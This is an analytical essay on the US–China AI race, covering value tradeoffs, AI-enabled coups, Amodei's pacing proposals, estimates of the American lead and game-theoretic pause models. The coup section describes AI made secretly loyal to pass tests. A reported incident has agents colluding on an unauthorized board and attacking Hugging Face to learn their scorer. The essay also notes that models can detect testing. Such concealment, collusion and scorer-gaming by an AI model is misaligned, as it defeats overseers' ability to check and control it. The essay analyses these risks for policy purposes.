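For Tomás B. and most of the world's population, the question is partly who would be worse off. An American, living in a democracy, can expect some say over an American superintelligence, but a Nigerian or Vietnamese citizen would have no say over an American or a Chinese one. One commenter feared that American AI might be more intrusive abroad, because Americans think democracy is right for everybody, while a Chinese system might leave foreigners to their own customs as long as they posed no threat. Another expected Americans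 to be kinder to outsiders because they respect universal rights and have family ties to almost every country. Several people wrote that this kindness had been true of earlier administrations but doubted that it was true of Trump's.

One reply cited a 2011 study by Christian Welzel, who used survey data from 87 countries to test the idea that Asian cultures resist values such as personal autonomy and freedom of expression. He found that Japan supported these values more strongly than the United States or Britain did, and that the difference between Asia and the West disappeared once he accounted for education and access to knowledge. This is good evidence against the claim that a Chinese future would be illiberal because Chinese people want it that way. But it is weak evidence of how the Party would use a superintelligence, since a government that no longer needs its citizens' work or consent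 has less reason to adapt to their values.

Some commenters argued that political systems would hardly matter, because a superintelligence would be so far beyond any human institution that neither the Communist Manifesto nor the Federalist Papers would help much in predicting its behavior. Another expected a Chinese lead to make outcomes more variable, raising the chance of both a benevolent world ruler and vast suffering. If so, the average outcome might be similar under either country's lead, but anyone particularly worried about suffering would still prefer an American win.

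Two of the replies limit what these arguments could justify. First, a policy rarely determines which country alone gets advanced AI. More often it determines whether China gets it six to twelve months after America or three to six months after, so the full difference between v and 1 is seldom at stake. Second, people ask which country's AI would be safer but not by how much. If the risk of disaster were 15% with American AI and 22% with Chinese AI, an all-out American effort to win could raise both risks and do more harm than a Chinese lead would. One commenter went further than Tegmark and suggested that autocrats would be the more cautious side, but officials in an autocracy also have strong reasons to hide problems from their superiors.

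These are the opinions of forum users, many of them anonymous, and neither government has ever had this kind of power. The institutional argument is the most convincing because it rests on differences anyone can observe today, but it supports an American win only if American institutions survive it.

### Dictatorship after an American win

*AI-enabled coups* considers AI that surpasses the best human experts in areas such as weapons design, strategy and hacking. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar think that heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects are most likely to attempt a coup with it, and that they could succeed even in an established democracy.

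The simplest route to a coup is to replace people with AI loyal to one person. A coup normally requires many soldiers to obey unlawful orders, and some will refuse. A head of state could insist that military robots put his commands above the law, and the armed forces might accept the robots without proper safeguards because they were rushing to compete with a rival. Once the robots were in place, he would no longer need the soldiers' consent.

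An AI's loyalty can also be hidden. A company head who had replaced most of his researchers with AI could tell those systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. That generation would pass the loyalty on to its successor, and eventually the armed forces might buy systems that were waiting for his order. Researchers have already built small "sleeper agents", models that conceal their aims until they have a chance to act on them. Military buyers would presumably test what they bought, but a company far ahead of its inspectors might know how to get its systems through the tests.

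A small group might also keep the most powerful AI to itself. The group could then have millions of superintelligent systems planning strategy, writing propaganda, finding gaps in the constitution and breaking into other people's weapons. Past coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when the plotters kept other forces from intervening. Exclusive access also makes the other two methods easier, because the plotters can ask their AI which systems to corrupt and how to avoid detection. In the report's fictional example, a government scientist named Nathan Reeves runs a secret national AI project in 2030. He replaces his staff with AI that answers only to him and gives every later system a hidden loyalty. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, robots surround the White House on Reeves's orders.

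In the discussion of Tomás B.'s post, one commenter thought a conspiracy of this kind implausible inside a company, because it would need a group of excellent researchers who were all willing to do something plainly evil, trusted one another completely, and never told anybody. He found it easier to imagine a lone chief executive with a secret backdoor. Another commenter replied that the researchers could be AI systems. That would require AI that can do the research without people, which Amodei warned may soon be possible. The prospect of such AI makes people want to win the race, but such AI would also remove one of the main protections against a coup by the winner.

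A coup in the leading country could extend beyond its borders. Davidson thinks the best strategy for anyone who wanted to rule the world might be to take over the United States first. If that plan succeeded, an American victory over China would end in the kind of lasting dictatorship it was supposed to prevent.

In the formula, a is the chance of any dictatorship, so it should include this possibility. In the worked example, a was only the chance that China won, which was 10% if America raced and 30% if it slowed alone. Suppose instead that every American win carries some risk of dictatorship at home, and that a dictatorship is equally bad wherever it starts. The chance of misaligned takeover is still 20% if America races and 10% if it slows.

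| Chance that an American win ends in dictatorship | a if racing | a if slowing | Slowing is better if v is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 30% | 0.47 |
| 20% under either policy | 28% | 44% | 0.42 |
| 30% if racing, 10% if slowing | 37% | 37% | −1.7 |

In the middle row, the value of a under racing is the 10% chance that China wins plus a fifth of the 90% chance that America wins. If the risk at home is the same under both policies, it weakens the case for racing only slightly, and when v is 0 it doesn't change which policy is better. The effect is much larger in the bottom row, where racing makes a coup at home more likely. The two policies can then end up with the same a, in which case only somebody who thinks capture is far worse than takeover should race.

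A race may make an American dictatorship more likely, because it encourages secret projects and quick military adoption and leaves less time to check AI for hidden loyalties. But a slowdown could also concentrate power if the government enforced it by taking control of the leading companies and merging their projects. If that made the risk of an American dictatorship 10% with racing and 30% with slowing, slowing would be better only for v above 0.67. Advocates of either policy need to say who would control American AI under it.

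Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend protections such as audits for hidden loyalties, monitoring, and security against insiders, most of which would also help against misaligned AI. They suggest that the risk of coups might lead people who don't believe in AI takeover to support a slowdown. A commenter on their post worried that leaders who feared a coup by their rivals would instead install their own allies in the AI companies or race even harder.

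The post also makes one of the few published comparisons that imply a number for v. Davidson argues that coups would deserve attention even if human takeover were only a tenth as bad as AI takeover, which corresponds to a v of 0.9. He granted this for the sake of argument and was not giving his own estimate. A commenter objected that if a successful coup destroyed 10% of the future's value but ended the competition that makes AI takeover likely, a coup would be good news for anyone who puts the chance of AI takeover above 10%.

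The reply in defence of the post was that a plotter would have to trust his AI with the seizure of power when most people would refuse to help him supervise it, which would give a misaligned system an excellent opportunity to take power for itself. If the AI handed power to the plotter instead, that would suggest that alignment had been going well and that AI takeover had been unlikely anyway. The reply also accepted that somebody with a v of 0.9 should be very careful about any measure against coups that raises the chance of AI takeover. The same applies to measures against China, because at a v of 0.9 a percentage point of m matters roughly ten times as much as a percentage point of a.

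### Whose interests count?

Much of the variation in v comes from moral outlook, and more facts about China or AI would not remove it. A person who cares mainly about people now alive will usually have a high v, because an AI takeover might kill all of them, while capture would leave most of them with lives they would want to keep. This changes if she expects a misaligned AI to keep people alive and comfortable, since people would then be powerless in both cases. She may also give separate weight to people the Party persecutes, because a Uyghur in a camp would not benefit from most other people living ordinary lives.

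People who value liberty for its own sake will set v lower, since prosperity can't make up for the loss of self-government. But to set v below 0, they have to believe that living without freedom is worse than not living, and people who say this about themselves may hesitate to decide it for everyone else. People who value self-government also have a reason to worry about racing, because a dictatorship in Washington should trouble them as much as one in Beijing. The bottom row of the table therefore applies fully to them.

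For someone who cares about the far future, v depends on the chance of reaching an excellent future, because so many people might live in it that everything else matters little by comparison. Suppose an excellent future is worth 100 times as much as a merely comfortable one, accountable control offers a 10% chance of it, and the future is comfortable otherwise. If capture always produced the comfortable future, v would be about 0.09, even though nobody suffered. If capture offered a 5% chance of the excellent one, v would be about 0.55. To estimate v, this person has to judge how much less open to new moral ideas a Chinese-led world would be than an American-led one, and whether the American-led one would be open at all.

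The possibility of vast suffering can outweigh all of this. Suppose that capture is normally worth 0.6 but brings a 5% chance of a future ten times as bad as accountable control is good, and that takeover brings no such chance. Then v is only 0.07. If the chance is 0.5% instead, v is 0.55, which is on the other side of the break-even value in the original example. Nobody has evidence that could show which of these two chances is closer to the truth.

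## What does slowing down do to each danger?

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei says he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of losing control of AI, which would lower m. He also thinks the United States can take that time without letting China overtake, which would limit the rise in a. There is some evidence for his claim about control. His claim about China looks doubtful when one compares a year or two with the size of the American lead.

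### Why slow down now and not in 2023?

In January 2026 Amodei still thought slowing AI was basically impossible because autocracies would press on (Puel 2026, *Dario Amodei pide que se frene el desarrollo de la IA*). By September he was no less worried about China, and in a passage Bauschard quotes, he agreed with Bessent about the "grave danger" of a Chinese lead. But he had changed his mind about m and about how extra time could affect it.

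He judges any slowdown by what researchers would do with the time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents or carry out significant deception or cyberattacks. He writes that slowing down to work on their alignment would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Today's models can do these things, so researchers can watch alignment fail and try to find out why. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* lists what he wants the time for: better day-to-day operations at the companies, aligning models with human values, more testing, and interpretability, which means understanding what happens inside an AI model.

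The same reasoning could justify putting off a slowdown forever, because next year's models will be better research subjects than this year's. Amodei answers that waiting has become dangerous, since he expects that within 6 to 12 months a misaligned swarm could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He thinks the time to slow down is when models are strong enough for researchers to learn from but still too weak to do irreparable harm. Nobody knows how long that period will last. He is less convincing about 2023, because he also says that society needs time to debate how to use AI, and a pause then would have provided that however weak the models were.

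### The evidence from Hugging Face

Much of Amodei's case rests on the July attack on Hugging Face. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated the attack and reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Amodei describes a "fanatically devoted collective" whose members sacrificed themselves for the group's success. But according to METR, the agents seem mainly to have been trying to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked.

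This is good evidence that today's systems can pursue aims nobody gave them, and can do so together. It is much weaker evidence about takeover, because an agent may break into a website to learn how it will be graded without wanting power for anything else.

The incident also bears on whether developers can catch such failures. According to Fortune (2026), Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion by itself, days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing, and had already reported it to law enforcement. Someone with a low m can find this reassuring, because Hugging Face stopped the swarm and the damage was small, while someone with a high m will notice that OpenAI was slow to recognize its own agents.

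Amodei's best reason for thinking that time would help is that such failures now happen where people can study them. He says that similar but less severe incidents have occurred across the industry, including at Anthropic. But companies must also fix the failures they find, and he offers no record of how quickly they have done so or whether a fix made to one generation of models still works in the next. Such a record is harder to compile when models can recognize that they are being tested.

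### Time or difficulty?

Mowshowitz calls Amodei's position "the operational excellence theory of alignment", the view that developers can reduce the risks to an acceptable level through very well-run operations and moderate caution. He agrees that careless developers make the risks worse, and he thinks safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems in practice. But he doubts that the same kind of care will be enough for a superintelligence, and he considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate".

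If he is right, success depends more on how hard alignment is than on whether developers get another year. Extra time lowers m only if the problem is moderately hard. If present methods already work, the time is unnecessary, and if a solution needs decades, a year or two won't be enough.

Two people can therefore agree about m under racing but disagree about how much a slowdown would reduce it. Suppose both put m at 40%. One thinks there is a 20% chance that alignment needs up to two years more than a race allows and a 20% chance that it needs far longer, so she expects a two-year slowdown to halve m to 20%. The other puts those chances at 5% and 35%, so he expects m to fall only to 35%. If slowing raises a from 10% to 30% and both set v at 0.5, slowing is better by her estimates (0.68 to 0.57) and racing is slightly better by his (0.57 to 0.55).

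He is the more pessimistic about alignment, yet he races because the only alternative he is offered is a short slowdown by one country. A halt that lasted decades and included China would appeal to him much more, which is roughly why the people with the highest estimates of m ask for a worldwide ban and have little interest in pacing.

### The three steps

Amodei's plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order. In the first, each leading company would give evaluators from outside groups such as METR the kind of access its own employees have, much as government supervisors work inside banks. The evaluators would check training methods and safety practices as well as finished models. Anthropic committed to this immediately. Evaluators hardly slow a company down, so they barely change a. They lower m only if they find problems and somebody acts on them.

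Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Most of the extra time would come from these limits, but competitors who agree to hold back may break antitrust law. By early November, *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (Seul, Kully and Serafino, 2026) was advising companies on how to reduce that risk. Limiting the pace also requires a way to measure progress. Nathan Lambert, who writes about AI models, argued on ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier, though he still preferred the idea of "pacing" to that of a "pause".

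Coordination with China could be shallow or deep. A hotline for reporting AI incidents requires very little trust. The White House has taken steps to establish one with Beijing, which Amodei applauds. An agreement on one narrow danger would require more trust, and a common limit on the pace of development would require the most. Amodei would accept a deal only if it is verifiable or too narrow for cheating to matter, which rules out a common limit until somebody can verify it. But of the three, only a common limit would let the United States slow down for longer than its lead lasts.

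### How large is the American lead?

The Mozilla report's figure of 4.4 months may overstate the gap, because it counts only open-weight rivals and, as Anthropic observes, Chinese laboratories now seem to be keeping their best models private. American companies also have unreleased models, which would widen the gap. *The US-China AI war heats up*, in the Washington Examiner, puts Anthropic's top model only 2.7% ahead of its Chinese counterpart, down from a double-digit lead. Converting that percentage into months requires knowing how quickly scores on the test usually rise.

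The lead in computing power is far larger. According to a forecast that Anthropic cites, Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, will produce 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. This comparison leaves out American chips made by Google and Amazon. But it exaggerates the gap in the computing power each country can use, because Chinese companies also train on American chips that they stockpiled before the export controls or smuggled through third countries. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* adds that they can rent the best American chips remotely in Southeast Asian data centers. Another study that Anthropic cites, which accounts for some of these sources, estimates the American advantage at about 11 to 1 if Washington tightens its controls.

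The US also appears to lead in spending. According to Brookings, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend a combined $650 billion in 2026, while Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, planned to spend a little over $53 billion across three years.

Scott Alexander estimated in November 2025, in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, that America had ten times as much computing power as China and that this was worth a lead of one to two years. If that conversion is right and the measured gap between models is 4.4 months, China has made up roughly 8 to 20 months. Anthropic thinks it did so by evading export controls and copying American models. Part of the difference may also be that American companies use many of their chips to serve customers, and that Alexander's conversion is rough.

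| What is compared | American lead | Main gap in the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Best proprietary American models and best open-weight models (Mozilla) | 4.4 months | Private Chinese models |
| American and Chinese models (Anthropic) | "At least several months" | No upper limit |
| Top model of each country (Washington Examiner) | 2.7% | No conversion into time |
| Total computing power (Korea Times, Parrack, Alexander) | 5, 9 or 10 times | How much of it goes into training new models |
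| Chips produced in 2026 (Anthropic) | Huawei makes 4% of Nvidia's output | Chips that China smuggles, stockpiled or rents |

By these measurements, China may be far behind in chips but close behind in models. This explains how Alberto could conclude that China is too far behind for pacing to endanger the West's position, while NDTV could report that China has continuously narrowed the gap.

### What do safety rules cost?

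Alexander mainly wanted to answer the complaint that safety regulation would let China win the race. He looked at the bills of the time, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which mostly required the largest companies to publish their safety policies, protect whistleblowers, test whether their models could help cause mass casualties, and report the results.

He then worked out the cost of testing. METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that do similar work, had budgets of roughly $5 million and $15 million a year by his estimate, so he allowed $25 million for a company to do it. Training GPT-6 would probably cost $25 billion to $75 billion, so testing would be at most about a thousandth of the total. People who worked at AI companies told him that the real burden was complexity, staff and delay, and suggested 1% instead. He added another 1% for demands activists might make next,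 such as outside audits and technology for tracking chips. Together, these would reduce a tenfold advantage in training to about 9.8-fold.

By his own conversion, that loss amounts to three to six days. Even if it raised a from 10% to 11%, someone with a v of 0 and an m of 20% should accept the rules if they cut m by one percentage point.

Chips matter far more. Alexander used projections from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, of the computing power each country would add in 2026. America would add 31 times as much as China without smuggling, and 10 times as much with smuggling at the usual rate. If Washington also let Nvidia sell China the advanced chips then under discussion, the ratio would fall to about 2. By his conversion, the fall from 10 to 2 is equivalent to 8 to 17 months. He found it odd that some of the loudest opponents of safety rules, including Sacks, also wanted to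 loosen chip controls.

He even doubted that safety rules slow America down relative to China. SB 53 makes companies report how they protect unreleased models from theft, which hinders Chinese spies as well as runaway AI, and chip tracking would make smuggling harder. Modest rules might also keep a small accident from provoking much harsher rules.

His estimate is a good answer to people who oppose disclosure and testing because of China. But it doesn't measure how much time a real slowdown would lose, since a company that waits a year loses a year even if complying with the rules costs little. Alexander recognizes that costs could add up, and considers a case where he is wrong by a factor of ten and ten such rules accumulate. Ten increases of 10% would cut a tenfold advantage to less than fourfold, a loss of five to ten months, which is more than the measured gap between models. He also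 notes that China means to compete mainly in applications, by putting slightly weaker AI into factories, drones and robots sooner, so even a secure lead in models would not reduce *a* to zero.

### Spending the lead

A leader who is L months ahead can spend up to L months on safety before a rival catches up, if the rival keeps going at the same speed. Stopping for four months uses up as much of the lead as taking a year to do eight months of work.

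How much the United States can slow down depends on how fast China moves. Suppose the United States is 12 months away from a dangerous level of capability at its present pace, and China has to cover the same distance plus the American lead. The table shows how many extra months the United States could take and still arrive no later than China.

| American lead now | China at 80% of the present American pace | China at the same pace | China at 120% |
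|---|---|---|---|
| 4.4 months | 8.5 | 4.4 | 1.7 |
| 12 months | 18 | 12 | 8 |
| 24 months | 33 | 24 | 18 |

Amodei wants one or two extra years. With its measured lead of 4.4 months, the United States can't get even one unless China's pace falls by almost a third. The lead of 12 to 24 months that Anthropic thinks America could have by 2028 would provide that time, but America doesn't have that lead yet. If China sped up to 120% of the American pace, it would erase a 4.4-month lead within 22 months even if America didn't slow down.

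The woman in the earlier example thinks there is a 20% chance that alignment needs up to two extra years. If every length of time up to two years is equally likely, a delay of 4.4 months would be enough in about 18% of those cases, and would lower her m from 40% to a little over 36%. With a v of 0.5, she should still accept the delay as long as it doesn't raise a from 10% to more than 21%. So using a short lead to slow down can be worthwhile, although it achieves much less than Amodei hopes for from a year or two.

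Distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a stronger one, complicates the picture. The Straits Times reported in September that the American agencies had accused Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI of this copying, potentially "with Chinese government awareness". *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) had already reported Anthropic's claim in July that its Chinese rivals were rapidly closing the gap through distillation.

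Copying shortens the lead, but a developer that only copied could never overtake, because it would run out of things to copy whenever the leader stopped. *America First* therefore suggests that American companies might be able to slow the frontier and keep their lead by coordinating only with each other, especially if they delayed releasing new capabilities while continuing to develop them internally. It concedes that this is speculation and proposes measuring how much of each foreign model derives from American ones. But the Hugging Face agents escaped during internal testing, so a company that keeps advancing in private protects its lead without much reducing the danger from misaligned AI.

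Stealing the model itself is more dangerous. Anyone who has a trained model's weights, the numbers that make it up, can run it, even if the company has never released it. If China stole the best American model, it would have a model as good as America's, and it could then pull ahead during any American pause if it had enough chips. Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours thinks it "entirely possible" that China is already stealing weights (Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*), but he gives no evidence of a particular theft. Lohn (2026), in testimony to a congressional commission on China, recalled that hackers took intellectual property from American technology companies in Operation Aurora in 2009, and that hopes of Beijing giving up commercial cyberespionage were disappointed. Better security is worth having whether one prefers to race or slow down.

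### Slowing down and widening the lead at once

Amodei wants to slow American AI and also wants democracies to hold a lead "as large as possible", as quoted by NDTV. His critics consider this either contradictory or naive. Elliot Leavy, who titled his response *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (2026), agreed with Trump that whoever wins AI wins. Amodei himself once told ChinaTalk it was "absolutely correct" that China would jump ahead if America slowed.

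The plan is consistent because a lead depends on both countries' speeds. In the left-hand column of the table, China's slower pace nearly doubles the time that a 4.4-month lead provides. This is why Amodei wants action against smuggling and unauthorized distillation as well as limits on chip sales. Mowshowitz agrees with him that there are other ways to restrain China and that the American advantage is big enough to allow reasonable precautions.

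It is harder to show that the United States will do these things, or that they would slow China enough. Trump has kept the controls on the most advanced chips but has been open to selling China Nvidia's H200, according to NDTV, and his administration has held back from punishing companies over distillation. China could also retaliate by restricting the rare earths that go into missiles and drones, and American data centers depend on many Chinese components. The plan needs China's pace to fall by almost a third, which is a lot to expect from export controls. The gap between American and Chinese models has so far shrunk while the controls have been in place, though it might have closed completely without them.

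A wider American lead may also be dangerous. Bauschard cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, the research arm of *Foreign Policy* magazine, which warned that if Beijing thought American companies were close to human-level AI, it might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort before the advantage became permanent. Any measure that holds China back to make room for a slowdown also gives China a reason to act early.

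Bauschard also accuses Amodei of treating AI as uncontrollable when it is American and obedient when it is Chinese. This is a little unfair, because in the passage Bauschard quotes, Amodei says that Chinese projects would risk misalignment, and that if they avoided it they could dominate democracies militarily, for instance with AI-driven drones. He therefore expects a Chinese lead to raise m as well as a. His argument is weaker where he says that American companies are "carefully preventing" the alignment risks that Chinese ones would run, since he wrote the essay in response to an American company's failure to prevent them.

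### Who gains from a slower race?

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), the political scientist Dave Karpf agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objected that Anthropic was winning that competition. A company in front benefits if everyone slows together, because its rivals lose the chance to catch up. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and reports said it would tell investors that its potential market exceeded $30 trillion. Karpf accepted that Amodei's concern might be genuine, but he did not think the industry should police itself.

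Bessent made a similar charge from the other side. He told a congressional committee that the large laboratories must not achieve "regulatory capture", meaning control over the rules meant to restrain them, and he wanted more open models instead (Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*). At the same hearing he described distillation as stealing. The two positions are hard to reconcile, since Chinese developers would not need to distill an open American model they could download.

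Some of Amodei's proposals since then would hurt a company seeking protection. He opposes any weakening of AI companies' liability for the harm they cause, and he wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws than Congress does. He would also let a government agency stop a company from training a model. But the biggest companies can most easily afford evaluators and audits, and an established leader loses less from a rule that keeps every company in its current position. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when that hurts the company and sometimes doesn't.

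The suspicion is a good reason to have someone other than Anthropic write and enforce the rules. But it is weak evidence about m, because a slowdown that makes Anthropic richer could still prevent a takeover.

### From October to December 2026

Anthropic began working with embedded evaluators that autumn. On November 30, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei set out five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing. Under the speed limit, the newest idea, companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait for itself. It also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, about a third of the 4.4-month lead, to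 improve security and alignment.

In September, Amodei had considered capping the computing power that companies use to make models more capable. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0*, reports that he now prefers capability thresholds, under which an agency would block a model that became dangerously capable without matching safeguards. A cap would slow a careful company as much as a careless one. With thresholds, a company that solves its safety problems quickly loses little time, so more of the lead goes to cases where delay lowers m. But thresholds require someone to measure capabilities and safeguards reliably.

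Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman followed Amodei within hours, calling for shared limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits would be raised only as safeguards are shown to work. Parekh notes that they named no government enforcer and no waiting period. OpenAI also disclosed that it had paused training its most capable models in September.

Others thought this was far too little. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, responded that "we must ban AI too powerful for humans to control" and pointed to a bill he has with Senator Bernie Sanders that would do so. From the other direction, *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) described a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

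Congress had passed no such law by early December. Republicans had mostly followed Trump in opposing binding rules, as Stanton (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, but Democrats had won both houses in November and would take control in January. Tighter chip controls were more likely to pass than any limit on American companies. Crowell & Moring (2026), in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, thought Congress might restrict chip exports before the new members arrived. Pressure for controls grew when Huang admitted to an affair with a former executive of a Singapore data-center company whom American officials suspected of being a Chinese intelligence asset. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, describe a bipartisan push afterward for stricter controls in the annual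 defense bill.

Congress was therefore closer to widening the American lead than to using it to slow down. A 60-to-90-day wait for every new model, imposed only on American companies, could use up a 4.4-month lead in about two generations if China kept up its own pace. The wait would also require a law. Wiblin thinks an AI safety bill could probably get the 60 votes it needs in the Senate, but overriding a Trump veto would take 67 there and 290 in the House.

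## How easily do the formal models change their answer?

Published models disagree about how such a law would affect the two dangers. A blogger's simulation from 2024 favors racing over stepping aside, while Roussel and colleagues find conditions in which a state would pause out of self-interest. The disagreement is smaller than it looks because each model depends on a few inputs that nobody has measured, and changing one of them by a few percentage points sometimes reverses the recommendation.

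### A simulation that favors racing

The simulation mentioned earlier, whose result surprised its author, puts a number on everything because the author was tired of arguments about racing that gave none. It uses the Monte Carlo method, which draws each uncertain quantity at random from a range of plausible values, calculates the result, and repeats this many thousands of times. Extinction counts as 0, and a future in which an international consortium builds transformative AI (AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did) without time pressure counts as 1.

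| Who builds it first | Chance of doom | Value if there is no doom | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, in a race | 10% | 0.95 | 0.855 |
| China, in a race | 20% | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| China, after the United States steps aside | 15% | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| International consortium | 2% | 1 | 0.98 |

The author draws the chances of doom and the values independently, so anyone can reproduce the simulation's results almost exactly by multiplying the averages by hand. If the United States steps aside, the future is worth 0.72. Racing is better if the United States comes first more than about 38% of the time. In the simulation it comes first about 53% of the time, which makes racing worth 0.75.

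That figure is low for a country the author believes is a year ahead. The simulation draws each country's date separately from a range that covers decades, so a one-year lead barely affects which country comes first. The author noticed the problem, and a commenter suggested drawing one date for the United States and putting China a year behind it, give or take a year. The United States would then come first about 84% of the time and racing would be worth 0.82, which strengthens the case for racing.

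Other changes of similar size reverse the result. Racing and stepping aside would tie if the chance of doom from an American system built in a race were 16% instead of 10%, or if the chance from a system built by an unhurried China were 11% instead of 15%. Nobody can estimate these quantities to within four or six points, as the spread of expert opinion shows.

The author argues for racing but rates a Chinese-led future almost as highly as an American-led one, at 0.80 against 0.95, which corresponds to a v of between 0.80 and 0.84. One reason is that the author sees a 35% chance that the people who control American AI would ignore the public and seize power. Racing still comes out ahead at this high v because stepping aside hardly changes m. The chance of doom is 14.7% under racing (the average of 10% and 20%, weighted by who wins) and 15% under stepping aside. But stepping aside raises a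 from about 44% to 100%. An American withdrawal therefore gives up every chance of an American win without making doom less likely, so racing is better at any v up to 1.

The chances of doom in the table were meant to represent a typical reader's views, not the author's. A footnote gives the author's own estimate as about 55%. In a later comment, the author put doom at about 60%, mostly in futures with a race, and at about 45% without one. With those figures, racing is worth at most 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.38, even if the United States always wins, and not racing is worth 0.55 × 0.85 = 0.47. The comparison is rough, because "no race" may include agreements with China as well as an American withdrawal. Still, using the author's own probabilities changes the model's result from racing to not racing.

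### Asking for a consortium first

The simulation also tests a third policy, in which the United States asks China to join the consortium and steps aside if it refuses. With a 10% chance of success, this policy is worth 0.748, slightly less than racing at 0.754. With a 20% chance, it is worth 0.774. Asking and racing break even at a chance of about 12.5%, though the author concluded that asking is worthwhile if the chance is at least 20%. The break-even chance rises to about 38% if the United States would win a race 84% of the time, and to about 18% if the consortium had a 10% chance of doom instead of 2%.

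A supporter of an international project objected in the comments that hardly anyone proposes stepping aside if China refuses. He would keep competing until China signed, partly because China would have no reason to sign if it expected no competition. If proposing the project has no downside, that policy is better than simply racing whenever the proposal has any chance of success. But proposing it may have a downside, as the author acknowledged, since either country could pretend to join and carry on in secret.

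Another commenter, who had independently built a similar model, questioned the assumption that China is certain to win if the United States doesn't race. Each side speeds up when the other does, so an American slowdown might slow China too. The author agreed but did not know how to include this. In a simple version, the United States slows down but stays in the contest, China becomes as careful as in the third row of the table, and American AI becomes no safer. This slower race is better than the fast one if the United States still comes first more than about 24% of the time. The simulation therefore favors racing only over complete withdrawal, and a moderate slowdown could be better than either.

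Another critic thought the author had assumed the conclusion by supposing that success at alignment depends mostly on how hard the problem is, and little on effort. If effort matters a lot, a race is dangerous because it favors whoever puts the least effort into alignment. The author replied that effort does matter in the model, since a consortium cuts the chance of doom from 10% to 2%. But stepping aside cuts China's chance of doom by only a quarter, and the choice between racing and stepping aside depends heavily on that reduction.

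One commenter also objected that so many arbitrary inputs give false precision, and that people might as well rank the outcomes. The commenter sketched a ranking for the most pessimistic, in which shutting everything down is best, the consortium is worth a little, and every other future is worth nothing. Another reader said this was essentially his own ranking. The simulation leaves out his first choice, since it has no option of shutting development down everywhere. But the author rightly replied that a ranking can't settle a choice between gambles without probabilities. Someone who ranks the consortium above an American win still needs to know how likely the consortium is.

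### When a pause serves a state's own interest

The simulation takes the other country's behavior as an input, whereas Roussel and colleagues model how two states would respond to each other. Each state either races or pauses, and then one of them builds superintelligence. In their model, a state that pauses takes every precaution but can still be the one that builds it, in which case the system is perfectly safe. If a state that races builds it, that state has a 15% chance of losing control of the system.

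The results depend on four variables:

- The capability gap is how far the frontrunner is ahead of the laggard.
- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0, where the loser does as well as the winner, to 1, where the winner takes all.
- C is the cost of an uncontrolled superintelligence, measured against the value of winning safely, which is 1. A C of 3 means that catastrophe is three times as bad as winning is good.
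- Technological uncertainty, σ, determines how far luck can make up for being behind. Roussel and colleagues describe it as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their formulas the two states' chances of winning always add up to 100%, so somebody always builds it.

The 15% is a judgment. It lies between the median estimate of about 5% for extinction risk in surveys of researchers and the 31% chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome in an older survey.

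Each state has two thresholds. If its rival is pausing, it should pause too when

C ≥ W/(1 − s) × (1 − e^(−B)) × R − 1

If its rival is racing, it should pause anyway when

C ≥ sW/(1 − s) × (e^B − 1) × R − 1

Here s is the chance that a racing winner keeps control (0.85), R is the chance that the rival wins if both do the same thing, and B = (1 − s)/σ is the speed boost from racing. With equal capabilities, a winner-takes-all prize and a σ of 0.1, R is 0.5 and B is 1.5. States then hold to a mutual pause if catastrophe is at least about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good (the first threshold). For a state to pause while its rival races, catastrophe has to be about 8.9 times as bad (the second threshold).

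The thresholds are far apart because a state that races against a pausing rival wins 82% of the time instead of 50%. A state that pauses alone wins 18% of the time, and its rival wins the rest, still with a 15% risk. Pausing alone therefore lowers m only from 15% to about 12%, while a, from that state's point of view, rises from 50% to 79%. In this model, unlike the worked example, a slowdown by one country is a poor choice for nearly everyone.

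Roussel and colleagues name four "worlds" after the possible combinations of thresholds. In Preemption, C is below both states' thresholds and both race. In Trust, both pause if each expects the other to, and otherwise both race. In Safe Harmony, each pauses whatever the other does. When the states have equal capabilities, Trust covers values of C between 1.6 and 8.9, and Safe Harmony covers values above 8.9. In Subversion, which occurs only when one state is well ahead, the frontrunner pauses while the laggard races to overtake it.

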